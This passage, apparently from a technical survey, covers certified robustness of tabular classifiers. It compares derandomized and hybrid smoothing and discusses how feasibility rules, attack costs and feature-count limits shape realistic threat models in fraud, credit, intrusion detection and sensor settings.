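Exact vote shares also allow much larger certified radii than sampling. On handwritten 1s and 5s with σ = 0.5, Horváth and colleagues certified 65.3% of the images at an L2 radius of 2. With the same model, sampling 100,000 noisy copies of each image certified none, because even a unanimous vote among that many copies can't certify a radius of 2. At a radius of 1.5, exact vote shares certified 79.0% of the images and sampling certified 78.1%.

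Because the stumps must classify noisy inputs, Horváth and colleagues choose each threshold and output to fit the noisy training data, again by calculation instead of sampling. On the breast cancer data with σ = 1, stumps trained this way reached 100% accuracy, while stumps trained on clean data reached 26.3% under the same noise.

The method avoids the NP-completeness of exact L2 verification for stumps because it certifies only the smoothed model.

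### Results on mixed tables

For the joint experiments, Horváth and colleagues standardized each numerical feature with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, so a radius of 0.5 means half a standard deviation. They set σ to 0.25 and trained one stump per feature. They limited the output for each category to 0.375 or 0.625, depending on which class was more common among people in that category. Changing one categorical feature can therefore move the total by at most 0.25. Without this restriction, the model was slightly more accurate on unaltered rows but much weaker against the worst changes.

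They report balanced certified accuracy, which is the average of the certified accuracies in the two classes. Besides Adult, they used Credit, a table with 13 categorical and 7 numerical features that serves to predict which borrowers will default. The table shows balanced certified accuracy in per cent:

| Features in the model, and categories changed | Adult, ε = 0 | Adult, ε = 0.5 | Adult, ε = 0.75 | Credit, ε = 0 | Credit, ε = 0.5 | Credit, ε = 0.75 |
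|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | 74.9 | 42.4 | 27.4 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| All, r = 0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 67.3 | 59.7 |
| All, r = 1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| All, r = 2 | 51.4 | 37.5 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 23.8 | 19.2 |
| All, r = 3 | 36.7 | 24.1 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 4.9 |

Categorical features help even against numerical changes, because an attacker with a small numerical budget can't change the part of the score that comes from them. On Adult at ε = 0.5, the model with all features does better with one category changed (53.9%) than the model with only numerical features does with none changed (42.4%). Numerical features also help against categorical changes. On Adult at r = 1, the full model reaches 66.0%, compared with 57.4% for a model with only categorical features.

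A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a balanced certified accuracy of 50% at every radius. On Adult, the model stops beating that baseline somewhere between ε = 0.5 and 0.75 when one category can change. When two can change, it is only 1.4 points ahead even at ε = 0. The false capital gain of $7,500 that the man might report is about 0.71 standard deviations above his true $2,174, if one standard deviation is $7,500. Certifying against that false gain plus one false category therefore requires a radius at which the model does worse than the constant classifier.

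The Credit figures also depend heavily on which rows are in the test set. Over five splits, Horváth and colleagues found an average of 65.3% with no change, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the 74.1% in the table comes from a favourable split. They also claim in the main text that at radii of 0.75 and above, a full model with two changed categories beats a numerical model with none. This doesn't hold on Credit at 0.75, where the full model averages 21.3% over the five splits and the numerical model averages 27.0%. On Adult, the averages hardly differ from the single-split figures.

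The five-split averages for all the tables with categorical features are:

| Data | Categorical features | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 1 and ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 2 | 78.1% | 46.7% | 12.8% | – | 36.5% |
| Adult | 8 | 77.9% | 66.2% | 50.7% | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| Bank marketing | 9 | 69.9% | 53.6% | 37.4% | 21.8% | 40.1% |
| Credit | 13 | 65.3% | 48.2% | 29.8% | 14.2% | 42.1% |
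| Mushrooms | 22 | 90.4% | 86.9% | 81.1% | 70.7% | – |

Only Adult stays above 50% when one category and the numerical features change together. On the mushroom data, which have no numerical features but many columns that point to the same answer, the model still certifies about 71% of the rows against three false categories. Having many columns isn't enough by itself, since Credit has more categorical features than Adult and loses accuracy faster.

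The choice of noise affects whether a model better resists numerical or categorical changes. Horváth and colleagues also certified robustness to L1 changes on Adult, using uniform noise of up to two standard deviations in either direction. With no categories changed, balanced certified accuracy fell only from 76.9% to 71.1% as the L1 radius grew to 1.5. But with three categories changed and the numbers unaltered, it was 17.0%, compared with 35.9% for the model with Gaussian noise. The heavier noise probably made the numbers less informative, so the model relied more on the categories.

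### Hybrid smoothing for any classifier

Derandomized smoothing depends on the simple structure of stumps. Delattre and colleagues developed hybrid randomized smoothing, which treats the classifier as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise to the numerical features and independently replaces categories at random, as in Lee and colleagues' scheme.

Suppose one categorical feature records whether an applicant owns a home, each noisy copy keeps its true value with probability 0.8, and 90% of the copies vote to reject him. Taken separately, both attacks fail:

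- If he lies only about the home, the share of "reject" votes is still at least 60%.
- If he shifts his numbers by 0.5σ and changes nothing else, the share is still at least 78%.

To find the worst case for both changes together, the method divides each noisy copy's likelihood under the altered row by its likelihood under the original row. This ratio is the product of a part for the category and a part for the numbers, because the two kinds of noise are independent. The lie makes a copy with the true home status a quarter as likely and a copy with the false status four times as likely. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst classifier votes "reject" on the copies with the lowest ratios, up to a single threshold t (here about 3.53) that brings the share of "reject" votes under the original row to exactly 90%.

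| Home status in the copy | Share of copies, original row | Of these, "reject" | Share of copies, altered row | Of these, "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 80% | nearly all | 20% | nearly all |
| False value | 20% | 50% | 80% | 30.9% |
| Total "reject" votes | | 90% | | 44.7% |

The share can therefore fall below one half, so the vote share alone cannot give a certificate. The largest safe shift, or joint radius, is about 0.32σ with one false category, compared with 1.28σ without one.

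Separate thresholds fail because the worst classifier's cutoff for the numbers depends on the category. In the table, it accepts nearly every copy with the true home status, but accepts copies with the false status only if the numerical noise in the direction of the attack is below zero. An analyst who considered only classifiers with one fixed cutoff for each part would find a worst case of 78% in this example and issue a false certificate. Delattre and colleagues prove the general point with a similar counterexample that has one two-valued feature and one feature with Gaussian noise.

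For any number of categorical features, let z run over the possible noisy versions of the categorical part, and let γ(z) be the likelihood ratio of z. The method finds the t that solves

p = Σ P(z | c) · Φ(ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε) ln(t/γ(z)))

and then computes the worst vote share for the altered row,

V = Σ P(z | c′) · Φ(−ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε) ln(t/γ(z))).

The certificate holds if V stays above one half for every c′ with at most r changed categories. Delattre and colleagues prove that V never increases as ε grows, so checking V at the full radius covers all smaller shifts. The certificate reduces to the usual Gaussian radius when no category changes, and to the discrete certificate of Lee and colleagues when no numerical feature changes.

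Gaussian noise makes the equation for t easy to solve. With categorical noise alone, the home-ownership example has only two ratios, ¼ and 4. A threshold between them accepts 80% of the copies, a threshold above both accepts 100%, and no threshold accepts exactly 90%. To reach 90%, the worst classifier has to vote "reject" on half of a group of tied copies. Gaussian noise on the numerical features breaks these ties, since two copies almost never have the same combined ratio. The accepted share then rises smoothly with t, and a program can find the single solution by repeatedly halving the search interval. The grouping that Lee and colleagues use for the discrete problem does not account for a numerical shift.

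The program still has to account for which categorical features the attacker changes, because features with different numbers of values give different ratios. In the Adult data, for example, sex has two values and native country has about 40. In text, only the number of changes matters, since every position draws on the same vocabulary. For Adult's eight categorical features, the program checks 8 choices at r = 1 and 28 at r = 2, which takes little computation.

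### The test on Adult

Delattre and colleagues tested hybrid smoothing on Adult with a linear support vector machine, which classifies rows by a weighted sum of the columns. They standardized the numerical features and one-hot encoded the categorical ones, but r counts whole categorical fields. The method certified over 30% of the rows up to ε = 1.9 with no categories changed, but none beyond ε = 0.75 with two changed. The paper describes this test as a sanity check for mixed features, and its main experiments concern a filter for harmful combinations of pictures and text.

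Those experiments give some idea of how much joint protection weakens the text certificate. When an attacker could replace words, the average certificate covered 1.02 changed tokens (words or parts of words) with text smoothing alone and 0.33 with hybrid smoothing. When the attacker could only append words, the average fell slightly, from 3.26 tokens to 3.07. Falsifying a category in a table replaces one value with another, so the word-replacement result is the closer parallel, though the smoothed classifiers in these comparisons use different decision rules.

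Noise on the categories also makes the base classifier's task harder. At the paper's default replacement rate of 25%, only about one noisy copy in ten of an Adult row would have all eight categories correct.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Derandomized smoothing | Hybrid smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ensembles of decision stumps | Any classifier |
| Noise | Numerical features only | Numerical and categorical features |
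| Vote share | Exact | Estimated from 10,000 copies, with a probability of error of at most 1% |
| Worst category change | Exact for the ensemble | Worst case over all classifiers with that vote share |
| Cost | 47 seconds for the numerical features of Adult, training included | 10,000 runs of the model per row, plus less than a second for the formula |

Running a linear model 10,000 times takes almost no time. But when Delattre and colleagues tested a large image-and-text model, certifying one input took about 500 seconds on a high-end GPU, three times as long as smoothing the image alone.

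The Adult results of the two papers aren't directly comparable, because Horváth and colleagues emphasize balanced certified accuracy, Delattre and colleagues emphasize ordinary certified accuracy, and the models and noise levels differ too. At the default settings of 10,000 copies and a 1% error rate, no radius can exceed about 3.3σ. A radius of 1.9 therefore requires a σ of at least 0.57, more than twice the 0.25 used in the stump experiments.

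The appendix of Horváth and colleagues gives ordinary certified accuracy, which allows a rough comparison. At r = 2 and ε = 1, their stumps certify 11.0% of the rows and hybrid smoothing certifies none. At r = 0, the stumps certify 19.1% at ε = 1.5, while hybrid smoothing still certifies more than 30% at ε = 1.9. This pattern would be expected if hybrid smoothing used more numerical noise, so it doesn't show that either method is better. Both methods are far below the 76% that a classifier would reach by always predicting the larger class.

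For a table with few categories, an analyst can also apply the reasoning behind the stump method to any model. The analyst lists every row with at most r changed categories, applies ordinary Gaussian smoothing to the numbers in each, and takes the smallest radius. The Adult row has 91 possible single changes and 3,080 possible double changes. With 100,000 noisy copies of each row, r = 1 takes about 9 million model runs and r = 2 takes about 317 million, which is roughly five minutes for a model that handles a million rows per second. The analyst must divide the allowed error α among all these rows, but this lowers the largest possible radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The analyst adds no noise to the categories, so the model loses no accuracy from noisy categories. However, each further change multiplies the work, and a column with thousands of postcodes would make even r = 2 slow.

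### MMCert and CertTA

MMCert (Wang, Fu, Zou and Jia, 2024) is one of two other methods that certify inputs with several parts. It is close to randomized ablation. As Delattre and colleagues describe it, MMCert keeps a random subset of the elements in each part, such as words or image patches, and certifies against a limited number of changed elements in each. For a table, this guarantee would cover a few falsified categories and a few numbers replaced by any value, but not small changes to all the numbers at once.

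Delattre and colleagues tested MMCert-style subsampling on about 100 pairs of pictures and captions that are harmful only in combination. When it kept half of each picture and caption, an average of 12% of the copies still counted as harmful, and the paper reports that no pair passed the threshold for a certificate. This threshold must be much higher than the 0.0046% in the paper's own hybrid experiments, since the average could not be 12% if every pair were below 0.0046%. The test still shows that hiding elements removes evidence that depends on two parts together, and a table has the same problem if a decision depends jointly on a category and a number.

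CertTA, by Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), certifies network traffic classifiers. Delattre and colleagues describe it as an ad hoc method that combines several kinds of noise and was built for that one application. Their own theorem, by contrast, applies to any mixture of discrete and continuous features.

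## Does a limit on the number of changed features match what an attacker can do?

A certificate protects a deployed model only if its set of allowed changes includes every change a real attacker can make. A limit of r changed features is a poor match for some attackers. It allows rows that can't exist, and it counts a change that costs the attacker 10 cents the same as one that costs $20. It doesn't cover attackers who change many features slightly, and it can force a model to ignore a fact that should change the decision.

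### Rows that cannot exist

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on neural networks for tabular data that respects two kinds of feasibility constraint. A structure constraint limits a feature to its permitted values, so a yes-or-no column can't contain 0.5. A relation constraint limits which values several features can take together. For example, if every link on a web page is empty, the share of links that lead to other sites can't be 20%.

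One of their datasets, Bank Marketing, describes 45,000 clients, and the task is to predict who will buy a service. Earlier researchers had written down rules for it by hand:

| Rule | Rows that obey it |
|---|---|
| The outcome of the previous campaign is "unknown" exactly when the client had no earlier contact | 100% |
| Students are single and at most 35 years old | 99.8% |
| Administrative staff have secondary education | 100% |

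Under the first rule, changing the number of earlier contacts from 0 to 1 also requires changing the outcome. Suppose a model's prediction changes when only the number of contacts changes, but not under any consistent pair of changes. Its count radius is 0, although no attacker can exploit the weakness if the bank's software rejects inconsistent rows. Restricting S(x) to rows that differ from x in at most r features and satisfy every rule fixes this. Mixed-integer solvers and programs that list altered rows can apply many such rules.

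Most tables come without a list of rules, so CaFA extracts them from the data as denial constraints. A denial constraint names conditions that can't all hold for a pair of rows, and CaFA tolerates exceptions in up to 1% of cases. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared these with rules from an older algorithm by Leslie Valiant, which permits no exceptions. They tested both on genuine Bank rows and on rows that they had altered to break a handwritten rule:

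| Rules | Number | Genuine rows accepted | Altered rows rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, best balance | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

An attack that uses the middle set misses some feasible rows, which only makes it weaker. A certificate that used the same rules would be unsafe, because the rules reject 11.7% of genuine rows and an attacker could submit one of those. A certificate should therefore exclude only rows that the deployed system rejects or that are impossible by definition.

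### Attacks that obey the rules

Ignoring feasibility also distorts attack tests. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that runs several attacks on a model and discounts altered rows that are invalid or too far from the original. Silva, Maia and colleagues tested it on a boosted-tree intrusion detector with two numerical and two categorical features, using 1,000 rows.

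HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed the prediction on 81.8% of the rows by writing values as large as 247,739 into one-hot columns that can only hold 0 or 1. The discount reduced its score to 0.12%. When AURORA repaired the altered rows so that each had one valid category, the attack still changed 42.9% of the predictions. A2PM, an attack set up with the permitted categories and ranges, changed 89.2%. AURORA counts a change of category as a distance of 2, and the typical distance for A2PM was 2.05, which suggests that one false category and a small numerical shift were often enough to change the prediction.

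AURORA summarizes the results as a score from 0 to 100. With valid attacks, the detector scored 65 on average but only 13 against the strongest attack for each goal. With the unrepaired image attacks, it scored 83 and 73, so a tester who didn't repair the attacks would have called the model robust. The score of 13 is more comparable to a certificate than the average is, because a certificate concerns the worst case. However, AURORA checks only whether individual features are valid, not whether the relations between them hold or whether an altered connection could still carry out the intrusion.

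CaFA's attack moves each numerical feature by at most one thirtieth of its range and lets categories change freely. It then freezes the least useful features one at a time to keep the number of changes low, and uses a solver to repair any broken rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it on Phishing, Bank Marketing and Adult, which have 10, 11 and 13 features. Successful feasible attacks changed 15–30% of the features on average, or roughly two to four features. A joint certificate is designed for changes like these.

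Much of the protection that an earlier study attributed to feasibility rules came from the weakness of its attacks. The study concluded that these rules make models much harder to attack, because its attacks reached a success rate of only 60% on Phishing under Valiant's rules. CaFA reached 87.6% under the same type of rules.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also edited 11 real phishing pages by hand, using the attack as a guide. Up to six of the 11 (about 55%) then evaded the detector. Following the mined rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, partly because the rules missed subtle relations between types of link. This is some evidence that a small number of changes is a reasonable proxy for feasibility, though the sample is small.

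Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, object that a limit on the number of changes doesn't ensure that the altered row makes sense. They instead penalize pairs of features that change together, with a smaller penalty for strongly correlated pairs. Raising income and credit limit together therefore adds a smaller penalty than changing two unrelated features. They use this penalty to explain and test classifiers, not to certify them.

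### The present state of attack tests

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents one of the strongest attacks. It runs a fast gradient-based attack first, then a slower evolutionary search on the rows where that failed. It beat all the other attacks in 17 of the 20 combinations of five neural architectures and four datasets. *TabularBench* (2024), by the same researchers, uses this attack to compare more than 200 models on five tasks in finance, healthcare and security.

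Pretrained models are vulnerable too. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested models such as TabPFN, which predict from a set of labelled example rows without further training. Small, structured changes to the test rows significantly reduced accuracy on tasks in finance, cybersecurity and healthcare. Replacing some of the example rows with attacked versions improved robustness.

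Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, ran CaFA against kernel machines, which classify a row by its similarity to the training rows. They compared a neural network with a standard kernel model and with a recursive feature machine, which also learns how much each feature should count. The table gives accuracy before and after attacks that could move numerical features by up to 3% of their range:

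| Model | Phishing | Bank Marketing | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94.8% → 38.1% | 87.8% → 80.8% | 84.3% → 61.3% |
| Standard kernel model | 92.6% → 36.8% | 89.7% → 85.6% | 72.4% → 45.4% |
| Recursive feature machine | 95.2% → 56.4% | 89.7% → 66.2% | 80.8% → 33.7% |

At this attack strength, only one of the two kernel models beats the network on each of Phishing and Bank Marketing, although Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on both datasets. The standard kernel model's resistance on Bank Marketing may also mean little, because about 88% of the clients did not buy, so always predicting "no" would be about as accurate. On Adult, the same model is less accurate than always predicting one answer, even before the attack. The figures after the attack include only rows that satisfy the mined rules, so the two numbers in each cell describe different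 sets of rows.

### Cheap and costly lies

Attackers also differ in what they can afford. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure a change by its price instead of its size. If changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ costs cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ), an attacker with budget B can submit any feasible row for which

Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ B.

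Raising a value may be harder for an attacker than lowering it, and some category changes may be harder than others. If each change is weighted by its difficulty, a feature count is the special case in which every weight is 1.

One of their datasets contains about 600,000 financial transactions, some of them fraudulent. They assume that an attacker can change the type of device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20. An attacker with $10 can change the device and the email domain together for $0.30, so a certificate for one feature is too weak. A certificate for two features covers that attack, but it also has to cover changing the card and the email domain together, which the attacker can't afford.

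A certificate for r features is enough against an attacker with budget B if the r + 1 cheapest changes together cost more than B. In this example, the three changes together cost $20.30, so a certificate for two features is enough against an attacker with $10.

Kireev and colleagues searched for attacks one feature at a time, choosing the change that moved the model's score furthest per dollar. With a $10 budget, which is too small to buy a new card, attacks on the fraud detectors succeeded 45.3% of the time on average across three types of model. The average success rate was 56.6% with a $30 budget and 68.2% with an unlimited budget.

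Attackers also care about profit, which Kireev and colleagues call utility and define as the gain from a successful attack minus its cost. In fraud, the gain is the amount of the transaction. Spending $20 on a new card isn't worthwhile to push through a $15 payment, but it is for a $2,000 payment, so large payments need protection against costlier changes. In a test on Twitter bots, where the gain depended on an account's number of followers, attacks succeeded 80.2% of the time with a budget of $1,000, but only 21.6% when each attack had to at least break even.

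The defender doesn't need exact prices, because a certificate that assumes changes are cheaper than they really are still covers every attack the real attacker can afford. Overestimating the prices is dangerous because the certificate may miss some of those attacks. When Kireev and colleagues trained a model to resist an attacker with $10, an attacker with $1,000 still made high profits.

A simple alternative is to drop every feature that the attacker can change. Within this threat model, the result is a perfect certificate, because no allowed change reaches the classifier. Kireev and colleagues measured what it costs in accuracy:

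| Task | All features | Without changeable features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

A certified model is useful only if it is more accurate than a model without the changeable features. For the Twitter bots, it could gain almost no accuracy over that model. For home loans, the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features, and dropping those 28 removes most of the useful information.

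Restricting the budget to changeable features also makes verification easier. If an attacker can change only three categorical features with 4, 10 and 60 possible values, each row has at most 2,400 versions, few enough to check all of them for every cost budget.

### Many small changes

A count certificate doesn't cover small changes to many features, and Yadav and colleagues give an example of an attack that makes such changes. They attacked an approximate kernel machine that classifies small images of clothing. Its accuracy fell from 89.7% on the unaltered images to 42.9% when the attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

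Box-NN's median certificate on the same kind of 784-pixel picture is 22 pixels, so it doesn't cover an attack that shifts several hundred pixels by 3%. Because the attack was on a different model, it doesn't show that Box-NN would fail.

A loan applicant can similarly round up income and savings, round down debts and add a few months to each job. An L∞ certificate, or one that allows an interval for each numerical answer, covers these changes if its limits are wide enough.

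### When the answer should change

Certificates can also be too strong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two opposite errors. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. The researchers made small changes to images, within the range covered by a model's certificate, until people saw a different class. The certificate guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, so its answer for the changed image had to be wrong.

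Count certificates can cause the same problem in lending. Suppose two applicants' rows differ in only one feature, which records whether the applicant defaulted on a loan last year. The lender should approve the first applicant, who did not default, and reject the second, who did. If the model approves the first applicant with a count radius of 1, it must also approve the second. A model that judges both correctly therefore has a radius of 0 on both rows.

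Certified accuracy doesn't reveal this error. The first applicant counts as correct and certified at r = 1, and the second may not appear in the test set. A lender who selects models by certified accuracy could therefore favour one that ignores defaults.

A natural fix is to limit the budget to features that someone can manipulate. An applicant can't edit a default in a credit bureau's records, so the certificate should hold that feature fixed. If M is the set of features open to manipulation, the allowed rows are those that differ from x in at most r features, all of them in M. The model's prediction can then depend fully on the default and still be robust to false answers in other features.

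This solves the problem for defaults but not for features that are both important and easy to falsify. Suppose one applicant earns $4,000 a month, while another earns $3,000 and claims to earn $4,000. If their other answers match, the lender receives identical rows, so any model certified to reject the second applicant despite the lie must also reject the first, even if the first deserves a loan. The lender can instead ask for payslips, which makes income harder to falsify or prevents the attacker from changing it at all.

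Kireev and colleagues don't require an altered row to keep its original correct label, because they consider a feasible and affordable attack a threat whether or not the correct label changes. That makes sense for fraud, where the payment stays fraudulent whatever device the attacker claims to use. But in lending, an applicant's circumstances can really improve, and a model that can't respond to the improvement treats honest applicants unfairly.

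### Guarantees based on costs and directions

Some methods build knowledge about the attacker into the model. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) limits how much an attacker can change each feature, based on how hard that feature is to change. The limit may be larger for increases than for decreases. For each possible split, the training algorithm finds the rows that an attacker could push across the threshold within these limits. It then chooses the split that works best if the attacker moves those rows in the most harmful way. For example, if spammers can cheaply buy followers but can't easily make an account older, the trees should rely more on the account's age.

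In a case study on Twitter spam, this training made evading the model 10.6 times as expensive as with the baseline, but the method doesn't by itself prove anything about a particular row. Kireev and colleagues also point out that separate limits for each feature can't represent the total cost of an attack. With a limit of $10 on each of 20 features, for example, an attack may cost up to $200.

A second paper, *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), proves properties that hold for every possible row, including rows unlike any in the training data. One of them is monotonicity. Let F be the model's score for "malicious". If x′ has a higher value than x in feature j and the same values elsewhere, then

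F(x′) ≥ F(x).

Suppose an intruder can pad a connection with extra bytes but can't send fewer bytes than the attack needs. If the score never falls as the number of bytes rises, no amount of padding can help the intruder. If the score is monotone in several such features, increasing them all together can't help either. A monotone model can therefore resist unlimited changes to any number of features, provided the attacker can move them in only one direction.

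Monotonicity guarantees that nobody gains by understating income or inventing debts. Exaggerating income will still help, because a lender wants higher income to improve an application.

Another property, called stability, limits how far any change to one easily changed feature can move the score. If the limit is c for each such feature, changing r of them moves the score by at most rc, because the attacker could make the changes one at a time. Every row with a margin above rc is therefore certified against changes to any r of these features. With c = 0.2 and a margin of 0.5, a row is certified against changes to any two.

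The method trains such a model by alternating between adding rules that improve accuracy and repairing violations that a verifier finds. It stops when the verifier confirms the property for all rows. A Twitter spam classifier with five verified properties caught 5.4% fewer spam accounts than an ordinary boosted-tree model and had a false-positive rate 0.1% higher. The loss of accuracy was small in this case, but global properties require the designer to know which features are cheap to change and in which direction.

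### Choosing a threat model

| Setting | What the attacker can change | Suitable guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | A few purchasable details, at known prices | Cost budget that depends on the size of the payment |
| Credit | Answers that the lender doesn't check | Limit on false answers, plus intervals for exaggeration |
| Intrusion detection | Many traffic statistics at once, within technical rules | Norm or interval limits, with monotonicity against padding |
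| Failing sensors | A few readings, to any value | Feature-count certificate |

Fraudsters expect to make a profit, so the cost of changing features predicts their behaviour better than the number of features changed. A count certificate is still useful if all the changeable features cost about the same to change, or if r is large enough to cover every combination of changes the attacker can afford.

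In credit, the right limit depends largely on which answers the lender verifies. An applicant who invents an employer can choose any name, so a limit on the number of changed features fits. Rounding up income and savings changes each value by a small amount, so an interval for each value fits better. A joint certificate can cover both kinds of change if it counts false answers rather than columns. The budget should exclude credit bureau records so that the model can respond to them.

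Intruders change network traffic, and the model's columns are computed from that traffic. A single action, such as delaying packets, can change several columns at once, so a limit on the number of changed columns poorly matches what an intruder can do. A tight guarantee has to account for how each possible action changes the columns. For actions that only push values in one direction, verifying that the model is monotonic is a practical substitute.

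Feature-count certificates fit failing sensors best. A broken sensor can report any value, including an impossible one, so feasibility rules help little, and its errors don't depend on how hard a reading would be for an attacker to change. If sensors fail independently, several failures at once are rare, and the operator can derive r from the failure rate. With 20 sensors that each fail 1% of the time, more than two fail together about 0.1% of the time. Failures are no longer independent if the sensors share a power supply or the temperature drifts, since either can disturb all of them at once. For a shared power supply, the operator needs to count power supplies instead of sensors. For temperature drift, the operator needs to add a norm-ball certificate.
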